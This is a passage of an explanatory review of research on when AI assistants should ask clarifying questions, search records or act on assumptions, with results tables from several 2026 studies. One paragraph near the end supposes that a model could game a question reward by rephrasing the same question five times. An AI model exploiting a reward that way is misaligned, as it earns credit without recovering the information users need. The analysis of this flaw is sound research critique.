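3. The model proposes five questions. For each question and each guess, it writes the reply that a user with that intent might give, revises the weights, drafts a new answer and scores it. The weighted average, less the cost of the question and reply, is the value of asking.
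4. If the best question has a higher value than acting now, REVOIR asks it, waits for the real reply and starts again. Otherwise it gives its answer. It can ask up to ten questions.

The weights come from written scores because the probabilities a language model assigns to text also depend on irrelevant features such as typos and length. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use "value of information" for the expected result after the answer, whereas Howard uses it for the improvement. This difference doesn't affect the decision, because REVOIR compares the expected result with the value of acting now.

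The penalty for a message depends on its length. It is zero up to a budget, such as 100 words for the assistant and 50 for the user, and then rises steadily to 1 at twice the budget. Users can set the budget easily, but length is a strange measure of their patience. Five short questions carry no penalty and a single long one does, although most people would probably rather answer one long question than be interrupted five times.

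When the user can correct a draft, REVOIR adds the expected benefit of a second attempt to the value of acting. It estimates the chance of a correction as one minus the weight of the likeliest guess, which is 0.4 for the teacher:

$$V^{\text{act}} \approx 0.72 + 0.4\,(1 - c) = 1.12 - 0.4c$$

The exact value of drafting first is 1 − 0.4*c*, where *c* is the penalty for needing a correction. The approximation is 0.12 too high because it counts both the 0.3 that a wrong draft is worth and the full value of the corrected draft. The two formulas agree if a rejected draft is worth nothing, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues assume it scores close to zero. That assumption is reasonable for factual questions, but a lesson plan of the wrong length is still partly useful. In this example, REVOIR would draft first whenever the penalty is below 0.55, although asking is better once the penalty exceeds 0.25.

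### Results on ambiguous questions

The first test used CondAmbigQA, a collection of 2,000 factual questions with more than one reading. For example, "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?" has different answers for the 1947 and 1994 films. GPT-4o-mini simulated a user who had one reading in mind, and also scored the final answer from 0 to 1.

The table gives results for the smallest model tested, Llama 3.1 8B. In the first pair of columns, the assistant's answer ends the conversation. In the second pair, the user can correct it up to five times. ReAct is a common way of prompting a model to reason before each action. Voting makes 20 ReAct attempts, decides by majority vote whether to ask, and picks the best of the winning attempts. The entropy rule keeps asking until the assistant's uncertainty falls below a set level. REVOIR and its information-gain version use the 100-word and 50-word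 budgets unless stated otherwise.

| Method | Questions | Score | Questions and corrections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| Entropy rule | 3.9 | 0.522 | 11.9 | 0.541 |
| Information gain | 2.0 | 0.526 | 3.6 | 0.560 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |
| Voting | 5.6 | 0.564 | 7.2 | 0.552 |
| REVOIR | 1.9 | 0.537 | 2.2 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, budgets of 400 and 200 words | 5.6 | 0.553 | 3.9 | 0.562 |
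| Shown the reference answer | 0 | 0.619 | 0 | 0.619 |

REVOIR's advantage here is mostly that it asks fewer questions. With about two questions, it scored nearly as well as ReAct did with four, but when it asked about four, it scored 0.544, hardly better than ReAct. Voting scored higher than REVOIR when the answer was final, but it used about 74,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per conversation, against 21,000 for REVOIR with the larger budgets. If each question or correction lowers the score by more than 0.008 points, REVOIR scores higher than all the alternatives in both settings.

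The comparison with information gain is the most direct test of the theory, because the two versions differ only in what they optimize. With about two questions each, REVOIR scored 0.537 and the information-gain version scored 0.526. With the largest budgets, REVOIR scored 0.553 with fewer than six questions, while the information-gain version scored 0.536 with nine. Both differences favor REVOIR, as the theory predicts, but they are small. On GPT-5.4-mini, information gain and the entropy rule came close to REVOIR's score but needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

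REVOIR also adapted when users could make corrections. With the largest budgets, it went from 5.6 questions to 2.6 questions and 1.3 corrections. It asked fewer questions at all seven budgets that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tried, and the total of questions and corrections fell at all but the smallest, where it rose slightly from 1.9 to 2.2. ReAct asked more questions when corrections were possible, and the entropy rule asked more than twice as many, which makes little sense when mistakes are easier to fix.

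Part of this gain may depend on a strict simulated user. Nine people read some of the conversations and judged whether the final answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user on 64 of the 71 answers it accepted, but on only 8 of the 18 it rejected. Six of the rejected answers looked fine but conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. Real users might accept such answers, and an assistant that relied on their corrections would then leave more mistakes uncorrected.

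### Does more reasoning lead to better questions?

More reasoning did not lead the model to make this calculation for itself when Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran ReAct on GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the low setting, the model asked very few questions and received few corrections, and its score improved only a little and unevenly. They attribute this to the model spending the extra reasoning on its answer rather than on whether it needs more information. This fits with Tsvilodub and colleagues' finding that reasoning models often went on to answer after noticing that a fact was missing.

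Asking less wasn't always a mistake, however. When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite used more than minimal reasoning, it scored higher by answering directly than with any method that could ask questions. Its direct answers tended to cover several readings, and for the Santa question it listed actors from five versions of the story. The judge didn't penalize length, so covering more readings helped the score. This also suits short factual questions, since the user can read the line that applies. It suits longer documents less well, because a teacher is less likely to want a single lesson and a half-term plan in the same document.

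### Cooking for people with hidden preferences

The other test, ADAPT, is closer to producing a piece of work. An assistant in a simulated kitchen has to carry out a task such as making an omelette for breakfast, for a user with preferences that it can't see, such as using non-dairy milk or serving drinks first. The score is the share of relevant preferences that the result satisfies. All methods used Llama 3.1 70B, and these are the results for users that the methods had not met before:

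| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Reflection-DPO, trained to ask | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always ask | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR without examples | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR with examples of other users | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Told all the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

REVOIR without examples nearly matched the assistant that always asked, while asking a tenth as many questions. With examples, it beat a model trained specifically for this benchmark, even though it asked all its questions before starting to cook and the other methods could ask along the way.

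The question-choosing rule may not be the main reason for these results, though. The version in the table estimates the probability of each preference separately. Another version used the same rule but treated each guess as a complete set of preferences. Without examples, it satisfied only 33% to 36% of preferences, no better than ReAct. Both versions asked roughly two questions, so how an assistant represents what the user might want seems to matter at least as much as how it values a question. The assistant also learns what people commonly prefer from the examples of other users before it asks anything. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues report no version that has the examples but asks no questions, so we can't tell how much the questions added.

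REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can run into the problem Boutilier identified. It would never ask about the tablets, because that answer is useful only together with the answer about pairs. It also can't yet mix questions freely with other work, such as drafting one section before asking about the next.

The users who answered the assistant's questions were all simulated, too. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues made the simulated user give unhelpful replies such as "Just go with your best guess" a fifth of the time, the method still had the highest score of those tested in the setting where the assistant's answer was final. But the people in the study only read finished conversations, so none had to decide whether a question was worth their time.

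### Which missing details matter most in software tasks?

REVOIR estimates the value of a question separately for each request. Another approach is to measure which kinds of missing information usually matter and ask about those. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) did this for software bugs. They had GPT-5 rewrite 500 reports of real problems from SWE-Bench Verified, a standard set of programming tasks, to leave out certain kinds of information. A software agent then tried to fix the bugs, and automatic tests checked its fixes.

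Given 700 of the shortened reports, the agent fixed 23.7% of the bugs, compared with 43.8% when it had the full reports. The difference of about 20 points is in effect how much this agent would gain by learning everything that the rewriting removed.

To divide this among the kinds of information, they trained statistical models to predict success based on which kinds were present. They then calculated Shapley values, which measure how much each kind changes the prediction on average across combinations of the other kinds. The table shows each kind's share of the total and how often it was missing from 112 reports that experts had marked as badly underspecified.

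| Kind of information | Share of importance | How often missing |
|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong, such as an error message | 34% | 65% or 33% |
| How to implement the fix | 18% | 37% |
| Software versions and settings | 16% | 3% |
| Steps to reproduce the problem | 14% | 12% |
| What should happen instead | 11% | 33% or 65% |
| Outside references | 7% | 15% |

Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that the information people most often leave out isn't the information that matters most. They say that expected behaviour was missing from 65% of reports and error information from 33%, but their table has these figures the other way round. If the table is right, error information is both the most important kind and the most often missing, which would considerably weaken their conclusion. Software versions support it more clearly, since they were rarely missing but fairly important.

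The ranking is tentative, since the confidence intervals overlap and Vijayvargiya and colleagues describe the order as a trend. Their models predicted the outcome correctly more than 80% of the time, which they compare with 52% for always predicting the more common outcome. That baseline is hard to reconcile with a success rate of 23.7%, because always predicting failure would then be right 76% of the time. The Shapley values measure how far each kind of information moves a prediction, up or down, not how much an answer would improve the work.

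Still, an error message is plausibly worth more than a description of the desired behaviour, because it can point to the file where the program fails. Similarly, a teacher's marked exercises from last week might be more useful than a general statement that the children should improve at subtraction, because the exercises could show exactly where the children go wrong.

The user also has to be able to answer the question. Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted a question as answerable if the full report contained the information and the shortened one did not. By this measure, only 37% of GPT-5's questions were answerable, though real users may know things they didn't put in the report. Answerable questions tended to ask for something the user could see, copy or do, such as "Share the stack trace" (the program's record of where it failed). "What is the middleware execution order?", however, asks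 about internal workings that most people reporting a bug wouldn't know.

The value-of-information calculation should include the chance of getting an answer. If the teacher had only a 37% chance of being able to say which plan she wanted, the question would be worth 0.37 × 0.28, or about 0.10, which roughly equals the penalty for asking. Searching her earlier plans might then be a better use of time. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also used their findings to train a small model, which matched GPT-5's success rate with 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1.

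## When should an agent search, ask or carry on working?

Even a valuable question wastes the teacher's time if the assistant could find the answer in her files or by trying something out. If the assistant does need to ask which format she wants, it can keep working while it waits, by writing subtraction problems that would suit any format.

*Nexus* (2026) describes a system in which an agent can look up past records while it waits for the user to answer a question. An action that needs the user's consent has to wait, and a question that expires without an answer doesn't count as approval.

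An agent therefore has more options than asking or drafting immediately. Wang and colleagues, who gave the example of a manager whose agents handle purchases, built a mathematical model of the choice between searching, asking and doing other work.

### A model with searches, questions and other work

The model divides time into periods. In each period, an agent can either search once or do one unit of independent work, meaning work that doesn't depend on the missing fact. The task is complete once the agent has finished this work and has the fact.

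The agent can also send the person a question, which stays open until she answers it. The agent can keep working or searching while it waits, and it withdraws the question if a search succeeds first. In each period the person is available with probability *a*, and she answers at most one question.

There are four costs:

- *w* for each period in which the task is unfinished
- *c* for each search
- κ for each question sent, because it interrupts the person
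- η for each answer she gives

A question that the agent withdraws in time adds κ to the total, but not η. The aim is to minimize the expected total.

Searches can fail for two reasons. The records may not contain the fact, and *p* is the probability that they do. Even if they do, a single search finds it only with probability α. Each failure is therefore evidence that the fact isn't there, and by Bayes' rule the chance that the next search succeeds after *k* failures is

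$$q(k) = \frac{p\,\alpha\,(1-\alpha)^k}{1-p+p\,(1-\alpha)^k}$$

With *p* = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the first search has a 0.30 chance of success. After one failure the chance is 0.15/0.70, or 0.21, and after two it is 0.14. If an assistant has searched the teacher's old plans five times and failed, its sixth search has about a 2% chance of success.

### When to stop searching

Suppose the agent has finished its other work, has already sent its question, and the person is away. Another search is worthwhile if

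$$q(k)\left(\eta + \frac{w}{a}\right) > c$$

A successful search saves the person the trouble of answering, η, and saves the agent an expected wait of 1/*a* periods, with a penalty of *w* per period. If *w* and η are 1, *a* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.1, success is worth 3, so the agent should search while its chance of success is above 1/30. With the probabilities above, it should stop searching after five failures.

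An agent that hasn't asked yet follows a different threshold, because a successful search would also avoid the interruption. With the same numbers, it should ask immediately if the penalty for interrupting is 1.5, after one failed search if it is 3, after three if it is 8 and after six if it is 60. When the penalty is low, the agent should therefore ask first and search while it waits. When the penalty is very high, it should keep searching past the point where it would have stopped if it were already waiting for a reply.

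### Why more work can mean asking sooner

One might expect an agent with plenty to do to leave the person alone for longer. Wang and colleagues prove that the opposite can be true. In their simplest case, one search settles whether the records contain the fact (α = 1). Let *p* and *a* both be 0.5, let a search cost 0.1, and let the other costs be 1. The expected totals are:

| Independent work left | Search first | Ask first |
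|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One unit | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with nothing else to do should search, since it would otherwise spend the time waiting. If it still has work, a search delays that work, whereas the person can answer while the agent keeps working. Adding one unit of work therefore makes it better to ask first, and the probability that the person has to answer rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

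The one-unit case also depends on the agent being able to withdraw a question. If the agent had to stop searching once it had asked, its best option would be to search first, at a cost of 3.60. Allowing withdrawal lowers the cost to 3.55, but the person answers more often. So an assistant that asks more questions isn't necessarily worse.

The benefit here is tiny, though, and it disappears if the penalty for an interruption is more than 1.1. A developer who can't measure the penalty that precisely shouldn't conclude that busy agents ought to ask straight away. The effect on the number of questions does seem general. When agents could search repeatedly, an extra unit of work raised the expected number of answers in at least 88% of the settings Wang and colleagues examined.

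### Several agents sharing one person

The decision gets harder when several agents need the same person. Suppose the teacher has three agents, each missing one fact. The costs and probabilities below come from an example by Wang and colleagues, but the tasks are invented.

| Task | Cost of each period's delay | Chance that the records have the fact |
|---|---|---|
| A letter to parents | 4 | 0.75 |
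| The lesson plan | 1 | 0.10 |
| A wall display | 0.5 | 0 |

The teacher is always available but answers only one question per period. A single search shows whether the records contain the fact, and searches, interruptions and answers take very little time or effort.

With only the letter and the lesson plan, she should answer the question about the letter first, which gives an expected total of 6.10, against 6.14 if she starts with the plan. If the display is added, she should start with the plan, for an expected total of 7.36, against 7.65 if she starts with the letter. The letter's agent will probably find the fact it needs without her, and she can then turn to the display in the next period. If she starts with the letter, the questions about the plan and the display will probably both still be waiting.

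The order of the letter and the plan has changed, although the tasks themselves are the same. A common way to manage a queue is to score each task by urgency and take the highest first. If the score uses only facts about the task itself, it cannot be right in both cases, because the letter would need to score higher than the plan in one and lower in the other.

In principle, a computer could find the best decision by considering every combination of tasks and outcomes, but the number of combinations grows exponentially. Wang and colleagues' alternative, the Pairwise Coordination Policy, solves the problem exactly for each task alone and for each pair. The difference gives the price of sharing the person:

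$$\Delta_{ij} = V_{ij} - V_i - V_j$$

Here *V*ᵢ is the lowest expected cost of task *i* when no other task needs the person's time, and *V*ᵢⱼ is the lowest cost of tasks *i* and *j* when they share her time. For example, suppose two agents have no work left and can't find their facts in the records, their delays cost 4 and 1 per period, and the person is available half the time. She should first answer the agent whose delay costs 4. The other then waits two extra periods on average, so the price is 2. The policy estimates the future cost of any situation by adding the single-task costs and all the pairwise prices, and in each period it picks the actions that minimize the present cost plus this estimate.

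Wang and colleagues prove that the policy is optimal when at most two facts are still missing. When no search can succeed and every fact has to come from the person, the policy is within a factor of two of optimal. When searches might still succeed, there is no comparable guarantee, only a test for individual cases that takes about as much computation as finding the exact answer.

In simulations the policy did far better than the guarantee. Wang and colleagues compared it with simpler rules on 864 sets of three or four tasks that were small enough to solve exactly:

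| Rule | Average cost above the optimum | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise policy | 0.07% | 1.9% |
| The same method without the pairwise prices | 1.2% | 21% |
| Always ask, costliest delay first | 31% | 236% |
| Search once, then ask | 43% | 138% |
| Always ask, in random order | 59% | 331% |

Most of the improvement over the simple rules comes from weighing searches, questions and work properly for each task. The pairwise prices add little for someone with three or four agents, although they can prevent a bad outcome. They help more as the number of agents grows, and with 48 tasks they reduced costs by 12% on average.

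The policy also needs decent estimates of *p*, α and *a*. When Wang and colleagues gave it an availability estimate that was 0.2 too low, its average gap rose to 0.74%, slightly larger than the gap for the version without pairwise prices.

They also tried the policy with language-model agents that had to choose the cheapest of four suppliers able to deliver by an unstated deadline. The deadline was sometimes in a packet of documents, among outdated revisions and requirements for other purchases. The agents made no mistakes, so differences in cost came only from the rules for searching and asking. When searches were expensive and the person was available a quarter of the time, the policy saved an average of 11% compared with the version without pairwise prices, with a standard deviation of 27% across the ten sets of tasks. When searches were expensive and the person was always available, it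 saved nothing.

### Going ahead on an assumption

In this model every answer and every successful search is correct, and an agent never acts on a guess. These assumptions simplify the mathematics, but an assistant for the teacher couldn't rely on them. Last year's plan may follow a format she has since abandoned, and assuming a format and fixing it later is often sensible.

*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies how far ahead a model should plan on facts it hasn't checked. In one test, an agent has to fetch a coin from a named room in a nine-room building without knowing how the rooms connect. A conservative agent plans only as far as it has seen, then looks again. An aggressive agent assumes the missing connections, plans the whole route and makes a new plan when it hits a wall. Some versions of the agent write the route directly,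 while others write a formal description of the building for a conventional planning program.

Both approaches solved a similar share of the problems. Without any information about the layout, the aggressive agents made far more failed attempts and saved few calls to the model. In other runs, Huang, Cao and colleagues gave the aggressive agents statistics such as "83% of the time, room_3 is to the west of room_8". These agents then needed about 40% fewer calls than the conservative agents, but still made more failed attempts. The conservative agents never received the statistics, so the 40% reduction reflects both the statistics and planning further ahead.

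The agents that wrote formal descriptions treated these statistics almost as facts, especially high percentages. They made the mistake of keeping a best guess and discarding the other possibilities. If a route depends on three connections that each hold 83% of the time, independently, it works only 57% of the time. The statistics in the experiment were accurate because Huang, Cao and colleagues calculated them from the test problems. A user's old files could easily be less reliable, and the experiment doesn't show how much damage bad statistics would do.

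One recommendation is that the agent plan far ahead when it has reliable background knowledge and mistakes are easy to undo, and plan cautiously otherwise. A compromise is to start by planning far ahead and switch to cautious planning after a certain number of failures, which worked well for some models but not all.

An agent can also test an assumption before relying on it. Fang and Ke's method, InfoSeeker, has a model run small experiments before it plans, such as moving a faulty robot arm and measuring where it ends up. With Google's Gemini Flash 2.0, InfoSeeker completed 80% of the faulty-arm tasks, while the best of four other methods completed 6%. With GPT-4o, the figures were 22% and 12%. But when the agent had to stack several blocks without knowing what it was holding, another method did better with both models. These models are old, and newer ones may check their assumptions without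 being told to.

### What a late answer is worth

An agent that carries on without a missing fact may get it partway through the task. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how much the fact still helps by then. They took 84 tasks from *LHAW*, the collection of long tasks with details removed, and disabled the agent's tool for asking questions. They then supplied the missing detail after a set fraction of the task's usual length with full instructions.

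The table shows the percentage of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. A goal is what the user wants produced, and an input is the data or file to use.

| When the agent got the detail | Tool tasks, goal | Tool tasks, input | Code, goal | Code, input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the original request | 80 | 57 | 83 | 83 |
| 10% of the way through | 78 | 46 | 86 | 100 |
| 30% | 50 | 36 | 81 | 92 |
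| 50% | 44 | 36 | 67 | 79 |
| 70% | 39 | 32 | 81 | 79 |
| 90% | 39 | 25 | 71 | 75 |
| Never | 40 | 33 | 46 | 63 |

On the tool tasks, learning the goal 10% of the way through was worth nearly as much as having it from the start, but most of the benefit was gone by the 30% mark. These tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% mark falls at the first or second action. An assistant should therefore settle the goal before doing anything else. For example, it should find out whether the teacher wants one lesson or a half-term before writing either, but it can probably ask for the class list a little later.

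Gulati and colleagues attribute the decline to the agent taking more and more actions that depend on its assumption about the missing detail. They assume that it can't undo those actions, which doesn't fit the code results well. An agent that learned the goal 90% of the way through still got about two thirds of the benefit of knowing it from the start, presumably because it could rewrite the code. Like code, a lesson plan is easier to revise than a purchase is to undo.

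They also say that a clarification after the halfway point leaves the agent worse off than no clarification. Their figures contradict this for code, where every late clarification gave better results than none. On the tool tasks, clarifying the goal late made almost no difference, and only clarifying the input late seemed to do harm. Each column is based on between 18 and 28 combinations of task and model, so a difference of a few points could easily be chance. The perfect score for code, which is higher than the score with full instructions, is a sign of how noisy the results are.

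When Gulati and colleagues let models ask freely on office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, typically at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Although this looks late for questions about goals, the delay may have done these agents little harm. The timing of a clarification about the goal made no reliable difference on these tasks, perhaps because agents rarely succeeded even with full instructions.

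### Do agents look in the right place?

Wang and colleagues' agents always know which fact they are missing. Real agents first have to notice that a fact is missing, then judge whether the records or the user can supply it. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 130 tasks on a simulated phone. The agent receives a log of 3,051 of the owner's past actions. If she asks it to book her usual restaurant for tomorrow, it can work out which restaurant from the log, but it has to ask her for the time and the number of people.

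Agents got many more decisions right when the answer was in the log than when only the owner knew it. Claude Opus 5, the best of seven models, got 76% right in the first case and 51% in the second. It asked for 44% of the details that it could get only from the owner, and the other models asked for 11% to 26%. Some agents noticed that a detail was missing and guessed anyway, while others didn't notice, such as one that booked a round trip on the dates the app had already filled in.

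Telling agents to check for gaps before starting helped considerably. With this instruction, Claude Sonnet 5 asked for 85% of the details that only the owner knew, up from 26%, and completed 54% of the tasks, up from 39%. However, only 43% of its requests were necessary, down from 60%. Agents given more of the log asked fewer needless questions, but they didn't ask more of the necessary ones. The smaller model Qwen3.8-27B asked for 34% of the necessary details with no log and 21% with all of it. Having more of the log may make an agent too confident that it already knows what the user wants.

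Agents also ask about things the user has already told them. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for different kinds of user, 53% of 609 questions were about a requirement the user had already stated, and only 24% were about one the user had left out.

An agent can avoid unnecessary questions by checking each one before sending it. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) limited customer-service agents to between one and three questions and added a step that compared each proposed question with a record of the user's answers and the facts found so far. This step blocked a question if the answer was in the record or the agent could look it up. It reduced their measure of the user's effort by 13%, with a slight loss in task performance. Without the record of earlier answers, the check blocked good and bad questions alike.

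In a shopping task, the check sometimes mistook the options listed on a product page for the shopper's own preferences and blocked questions that the agent should have asked. An agent that learns a shop stocks boots in brown still doesn't know whether the customer wants brown.

In *Asking for What Was Never Requested*, Levy, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained a model to search the records before asking the customer. In their example, a customer wants to change the boots in an order to size 8 but remembers neither the order number nor the email address on the account. An untrained agent asked for these details sixteen times and never changed the boots. The trained agent used the customer's name and postcode to find the account, the account to find the order, and the order to find the right boots in size 8. It couldn't have planned all the searches at the start because each one depended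 on the result of the one before.

Levy and colleagues stopped the model partway through a factual question that required several searches. They had it propose eight possible next searches, continued from each one, and trained it to prefer those that led to more of the necessary evidence. On the test with the longest chains, the model found 90% of the evidence after training, up from 78% before, with the same number of searches.

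The skill carried over to a simulated shop without further training. Over 25 retail tasks, the success rate rose from about 12% to 33%. A model fifteen times as large succeeded on about 18%, and the customer had to send it 1.6 to 1.8 more follow-up messages per conversation. But the trained model was better at choosing what to look up than at judging when to stop. On StrategyQA, one of the factual tests, it often stopped before finding the evidence the answer depended on. Its final answers were not measurably better than the untrained model's on any of the three tests, even where it had found more evidence.

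## Can models be trained to gather the missing information?

Training can make a model ask more questions, but training it to ask useful ones is harder because the trainer needs a rule for telling good questions from bad ones. Levy and colleagues could check whether each search found more of the evidence needed to answer a factual question. For a lesson plan, researchers can use the masked part of the task in a similar way, but they have to decide whether to reward the model for asking about the hidden part, for uncovering something new in it, or for producing a better final plan.

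### A point for any hidden sentence

Huang and colleagues decided against scoring the finished document. The documents tend to be over 500 tokens long and useful questions are rare early in training, so the score would reveal little about any single question. Instead, they split the hidden information into numbered sentences and ask the simulated user which ones it would cite in answering the question *q*ₜ. If *A*(*q*ₜ) is that list and *H* is the set of all hidden sentences, the reward is

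$$r_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } A(q_t) \cap H \neq \varnothing \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The simulated user can cite only hidden sentences, so a question earns a point whenever the list isn't empty.

The trained model, Qwen-2.5-7B, can ask up to five questions. An unmodified GPT-4o then writes the document no matter which model asked the questions, so differences in the score come from the questions and not from writing skill. The average reward stayed near zero for about the first ten training steps, climbed until about step 35 and then fluctuated around 0.7 to 0.8.

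On the checklist, documents based on the trained model's questions scored 0.65, compared with 0.50 for the same model before training. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example conversations, lowered the score from 0.50 to 0.46, and lowered GPT-4o's score as a questioner from 0.51 to 0.47. The examples came from a language model that had the whole task description. This may explain the poor results, because that model didn't have to find the missing information, so its examples show how to word a question but not how to find a gap. GPT-4o scored 0.57 after training on questions from transcripts of real meetings.

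The gains varied a lot between fields:

| Who asks the questions | Social science | Technology | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| o3-mini | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Qwen, untrained | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Qwen, supervised fine-tuning | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.71 |

On technology tasks, reinforcement learning raised the model's score by only 0.05, to about the same level as o3-mini. Huang and colleagues suggest that these tasks are more procedural and so depend less on open-ended clarification.

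They also report that people favoured the trained model's questions "by 42%" and its outlines by 28%, where each figure is wins minus losses. Three annotators compared 30 pairs of outputs from the trained model and o3-mini. They preferred the trained model's questions 62% of the time and o3-mini's 20%, with ties in the rest. For outlines, the split was 50% to 22%. The annotators were told to prefer questions that would inspire new ideas in a brainstorming session over questions that clarify surface details, so the 42-point margin is weak evidence about whether the questions recovered missing information. The outline result is more relevant because the annotators judged outlines partly by the hidden requirements, but 30 pairs is a small sample.

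As printed, the reward has no penalty for asking about the same sentence twice. A model could earn five points by asking one question, such as which sections the plan needs, in five different wordings. The trained model can't have relied entirely on this, because its documents kept improving up to the fifth question. The reward also encourages the model to ask for professional expertise, because the hidden half of each task includes the expert's procedure. This may explain why the trained model asks the teacher how to structure lesson plans.

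### Credit only for new details

Zhang and colleagues avoid the first problem with DialogGRPO, published in November 2026. It gives a question credit for details that are new to the assistant and for how well the conversation can go afterwards. The name comes from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same point and favours those that score above the group's average.

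Before training starts, DialogGRPO maps out possible conversations as a graph:

1. Each point in the graph is a set of details that the assistant knows. The first point contains whatever the vague request states.
2. A strong language model, GLM-5.1, sees the missing details and writes several candidate questions.
3. A simulated user answers each one. If the answer contains a new detail, it leads to a new point. If it doesn't, the question stays in the graph as an example of a wasted turn.
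4. This continues until the assistant has every detail, has enough to answer well, or reaches a limit on the number of questions.

Points with the same details merge, so asking about quizzes and then graded activities leads to the same place as asking in the opposite order. If a question uncovers |Δ| new details, its reward is

$$R = \alpha \min(|\Delta|, \delta) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(F_1^{(k)} - \lambda L_k\big)$$

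The first term rewards new details, up to a cap δ. The second is a look-ahead value, computed by sampling *K* ways the conversation could continue in the graph and averaging the coverage score *F*₁ at the end of each, less a small penalty λ for each further question. A question that uncovers nothing gets the average look-ahead value of the questions at that point, minus λ.

Suppose the assistant knows that the teacher wants step-by-step teaching, but not that she wants quizzes and graded activities. With made-up values of α = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, and a final coverage of 1 once it knows everything, the rewards are:

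| Question | New details | Look-ahead value | Reward | Training weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do you check understanding, and do all pupils do the same tasks? | 2 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 3.5 |
| How do you check understanding? | 1 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.9 |
| Do you want step-by-step teaching? | 0 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.3 |

DialogGRPO computes the weights by subtracting the group's average reward from each reward, dividing by the standard deviation and taking the exponential (here with the scaling constant β set to 1). The model then learns to imitate each question in proportion to its weight. The model's input never includes the missing details. Training needs no further simulated conversations because every question and answer is already in the graph.

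The results on VagueBench for Qwen3.5-27B were:

| Version | Asked, complete | Asked, intent-vague | Asked, fully vague | Coverage, complete | Coverage, intent-vague | Coverage, fully vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.6% | 1.6% | 2.0% | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Imitating the best paths in the graph | 6.4% | 82.0% | 85.6% | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| DialogGRPO | 5.2% | 88.4% | 91.2% | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

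The trained model asked about nearly every vague query but only 5.2% of complete ones (13 out of 250). The untrained model, when prompted to ask, asked about 42.8% of complete queries. Zhang and colleagues credit the comparison within groups, which they say discourages asking when every candidate question is weak. But the comparison as printed includes only questions, so equally weak questions would all get the same weight, and answering would be favored no more than before. Plain imitation of the best paths produced nearly the same restraint, so the model probably learned when to stop by seeing where good conversations do.

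Coverage on complete queries rose by 0.16, although the model hardly ever asked about them. Training must therefore also have changed how it answers, perhaps by making it follow the request more closely. Coverage on intent-vague queries rose by only 0.15, which is weak evidence that the questions helped. The evidence from the smaller Llama 3.1 8B is also weak. On intent-vague queries, DialogGRPO's version asked 77% of the time and scored 0.61, while *COLLABLLM*'s version asked 3% of the time and scored 0.59. Asking does seem to have helped on fully vague queries, where Qwen's coverage rose by 0.29 and DialogGRPO's Llama beat *COLLABLLM*'s by 0.49 to 0.37.

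The look-ahead term contributed more to coverage than the reward for new details. Removing the look-ahead term lowered coverage by 0.06 on intent-vague queries and 0.07 on fully vague ones, which put the model slightly below plain imitation. Removing the reward for new details lowered coverage by 0.04 and 0.01 respectively, and the model recovered somewhat fewer details per question.

The training to ask clarifying questions carried over only partly to other tests. On AmbigQA, a set of factual questions, Qwen asked for clarification on 16% of the ambiguous ones after training, up from 1%, and a trained Gemma model did so on 34%. On MultiWOZ, where an assistant completes tasks such as bookings, Qwen's success rate rose from 11% to 25% and Gemma's from 15% to 18%, while GPT-5.4 reached 40% without the training. The VagueBench results may also be somewhat inflated, because GLM-5.1 both wrote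 the training questions and played the user in the test.

### Nine questions before a research report

Luo and colleagues judge *IntentRL* partly by the research reports that a separate system writes after the questions, but those reports play no part in training. The reward again applies to each question. For a question that isn't a repeat or off the point, it is

$$R = 2s + f$$

Here *s* measures how close the question is in meaning to the most similar hidden wish that the agent should pursue at that stage. The format score *f* is 1 for a single question, 0.5 for two at once and 0 for more. *IntentRL* therefore discourages asking two questions at once, which DialogGRPO favours. It also penalises repetition heavily, giving −3 for the first repeated question and −7 for the second, compared with 2.6 for a well-formed question with a similarity of 0.8.

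Training has two stages. The first uses 2,347 turns of dialogue, which Luo and colleagues generated from 50 research tasks by working out which questions make sense only after others. The second adds conversations in which the agent questions a simulated user, and the penalties apply only in this stage.

Without the penalties, the agent scored just as well on prewritten conversations, but in live ones the share of its questions that matched a hidden wish fell from 36% to 13%. This suggests that the missing penalty in Huang and colleagues' reward could be a problem in practice. When a language model's judgement replaced the similarity measure, only 4% of the questions matched.

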